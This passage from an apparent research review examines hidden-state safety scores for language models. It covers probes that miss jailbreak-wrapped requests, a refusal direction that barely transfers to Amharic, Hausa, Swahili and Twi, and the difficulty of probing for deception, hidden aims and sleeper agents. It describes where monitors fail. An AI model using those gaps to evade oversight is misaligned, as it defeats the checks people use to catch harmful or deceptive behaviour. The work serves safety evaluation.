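Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests but cause more false alarms, which are already common. A bigger probe didn't reliably help. The probes use only 64 directions of the hidden state, and Doda found that 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless requests lay in those directions. For a random direction in a space of width 4096, the share would be 64/4096, or 1.6%, so the probes had access to almost none of the difference.

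In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe did fire on that request but had stopped firing by the end of the prompt. However, the probes also fired somewhere in every harmless prompt, which weakens this evidence. A model of the whole sequence of hidden states did much better, flagging 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and 6% to 15% of the harmless ones. But none of the test sets put harmless requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers, so the sequence model may partly be detecting the wrappers or the length they add.

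Two models could get different geometric scores just because evidence of harm is available at the last token in one model and only at the tokens of the request in the other.

### Harm in other languages

Nearly all the scores described so far use English prompts. Oppong and colleagues tested whether the English refusal direction carries over to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language, they took the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

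share kept = (English direction · other language's direction)/(English direction · English direction)

| Language, literal translations | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

A negative value means that harmful prompts moved slightly in the opposite direction. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture made little difference to most of these figures, so unfamiliar idioms aren't the main problem. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* also finds that harmful and harmless prompts are less separated in languages with little training data, and attributes safety failures in those languages to this weaker separation.

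The figures don't directly measure how often the models would comply, because Oppong and colleagues examined hidden states rather than answers. Mean differences can also reflect much that is unrelated to harm, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* showed that recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal in every language. Still, a score computed from English prompts can't establish a model's safety in Hausa. A benchmark would need separate harmful and harmless prompts for each language, checked by native speakers, and would probably have to report each language's score separately.

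### Deception and hidden aims

None of the scores in this section measures whether a model is deceiving its users or pursuing a hidden aim. N-GLARE measures reactions to jailbreaks, and the moral-category work measures how models sort right from wrong. A model with a hidden aim could do well on both, because it might refuse every harmful request and would need a good grasp of human morality to avoid suspicion.

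Polarity-aware probing comes closest, since CCS was designed to find what a model internally treats as true, regardless of what it writes. But the method covers stereotypes and harmful claims, not the model's own intentions. Sadiekh and colleagues also cite Farquhar and colleagues, who found that CCS can pick up irrelevant features of the text.

Jiang and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. Using such probes to rank unrelated models would be much harder. Researchers can give every model the same harmful request, but they have no standard prompt that makes every deceptive model deceive. They also have few confirmed examples of deception that arose without being trained for, so they would have little to validate a score against.

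### Who can run the test?

All these methods require access to a model's hidden states, and the tests by Jiang and colleagues also alter them. The developers of the strongest models keep their weights private, so outsiders with ordinary access can't compute these scores for the models whose safety matters most. The evidence comes from much smaller models. The largest in the N-GLARE table has 72 billion parameters, and the deliberately altered models have 2 to 3 billion.

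A developer could publish a score computed on its own model, but a single number would be hard for others to check. The developer could choose the layer, the prompts and the averaging method after seeing the results, and each choice can change the ranking. Outside evaluators would need enough access to make those choices themselves, with prompts the developer hasn't seen. Jiang and colleagues mention evaluators with negotiated access as one group who could run their audit. Those without access can use behavioural tests and comparisons built from models' answers, which work on closed models but can't measure how close a refusal came to failing.
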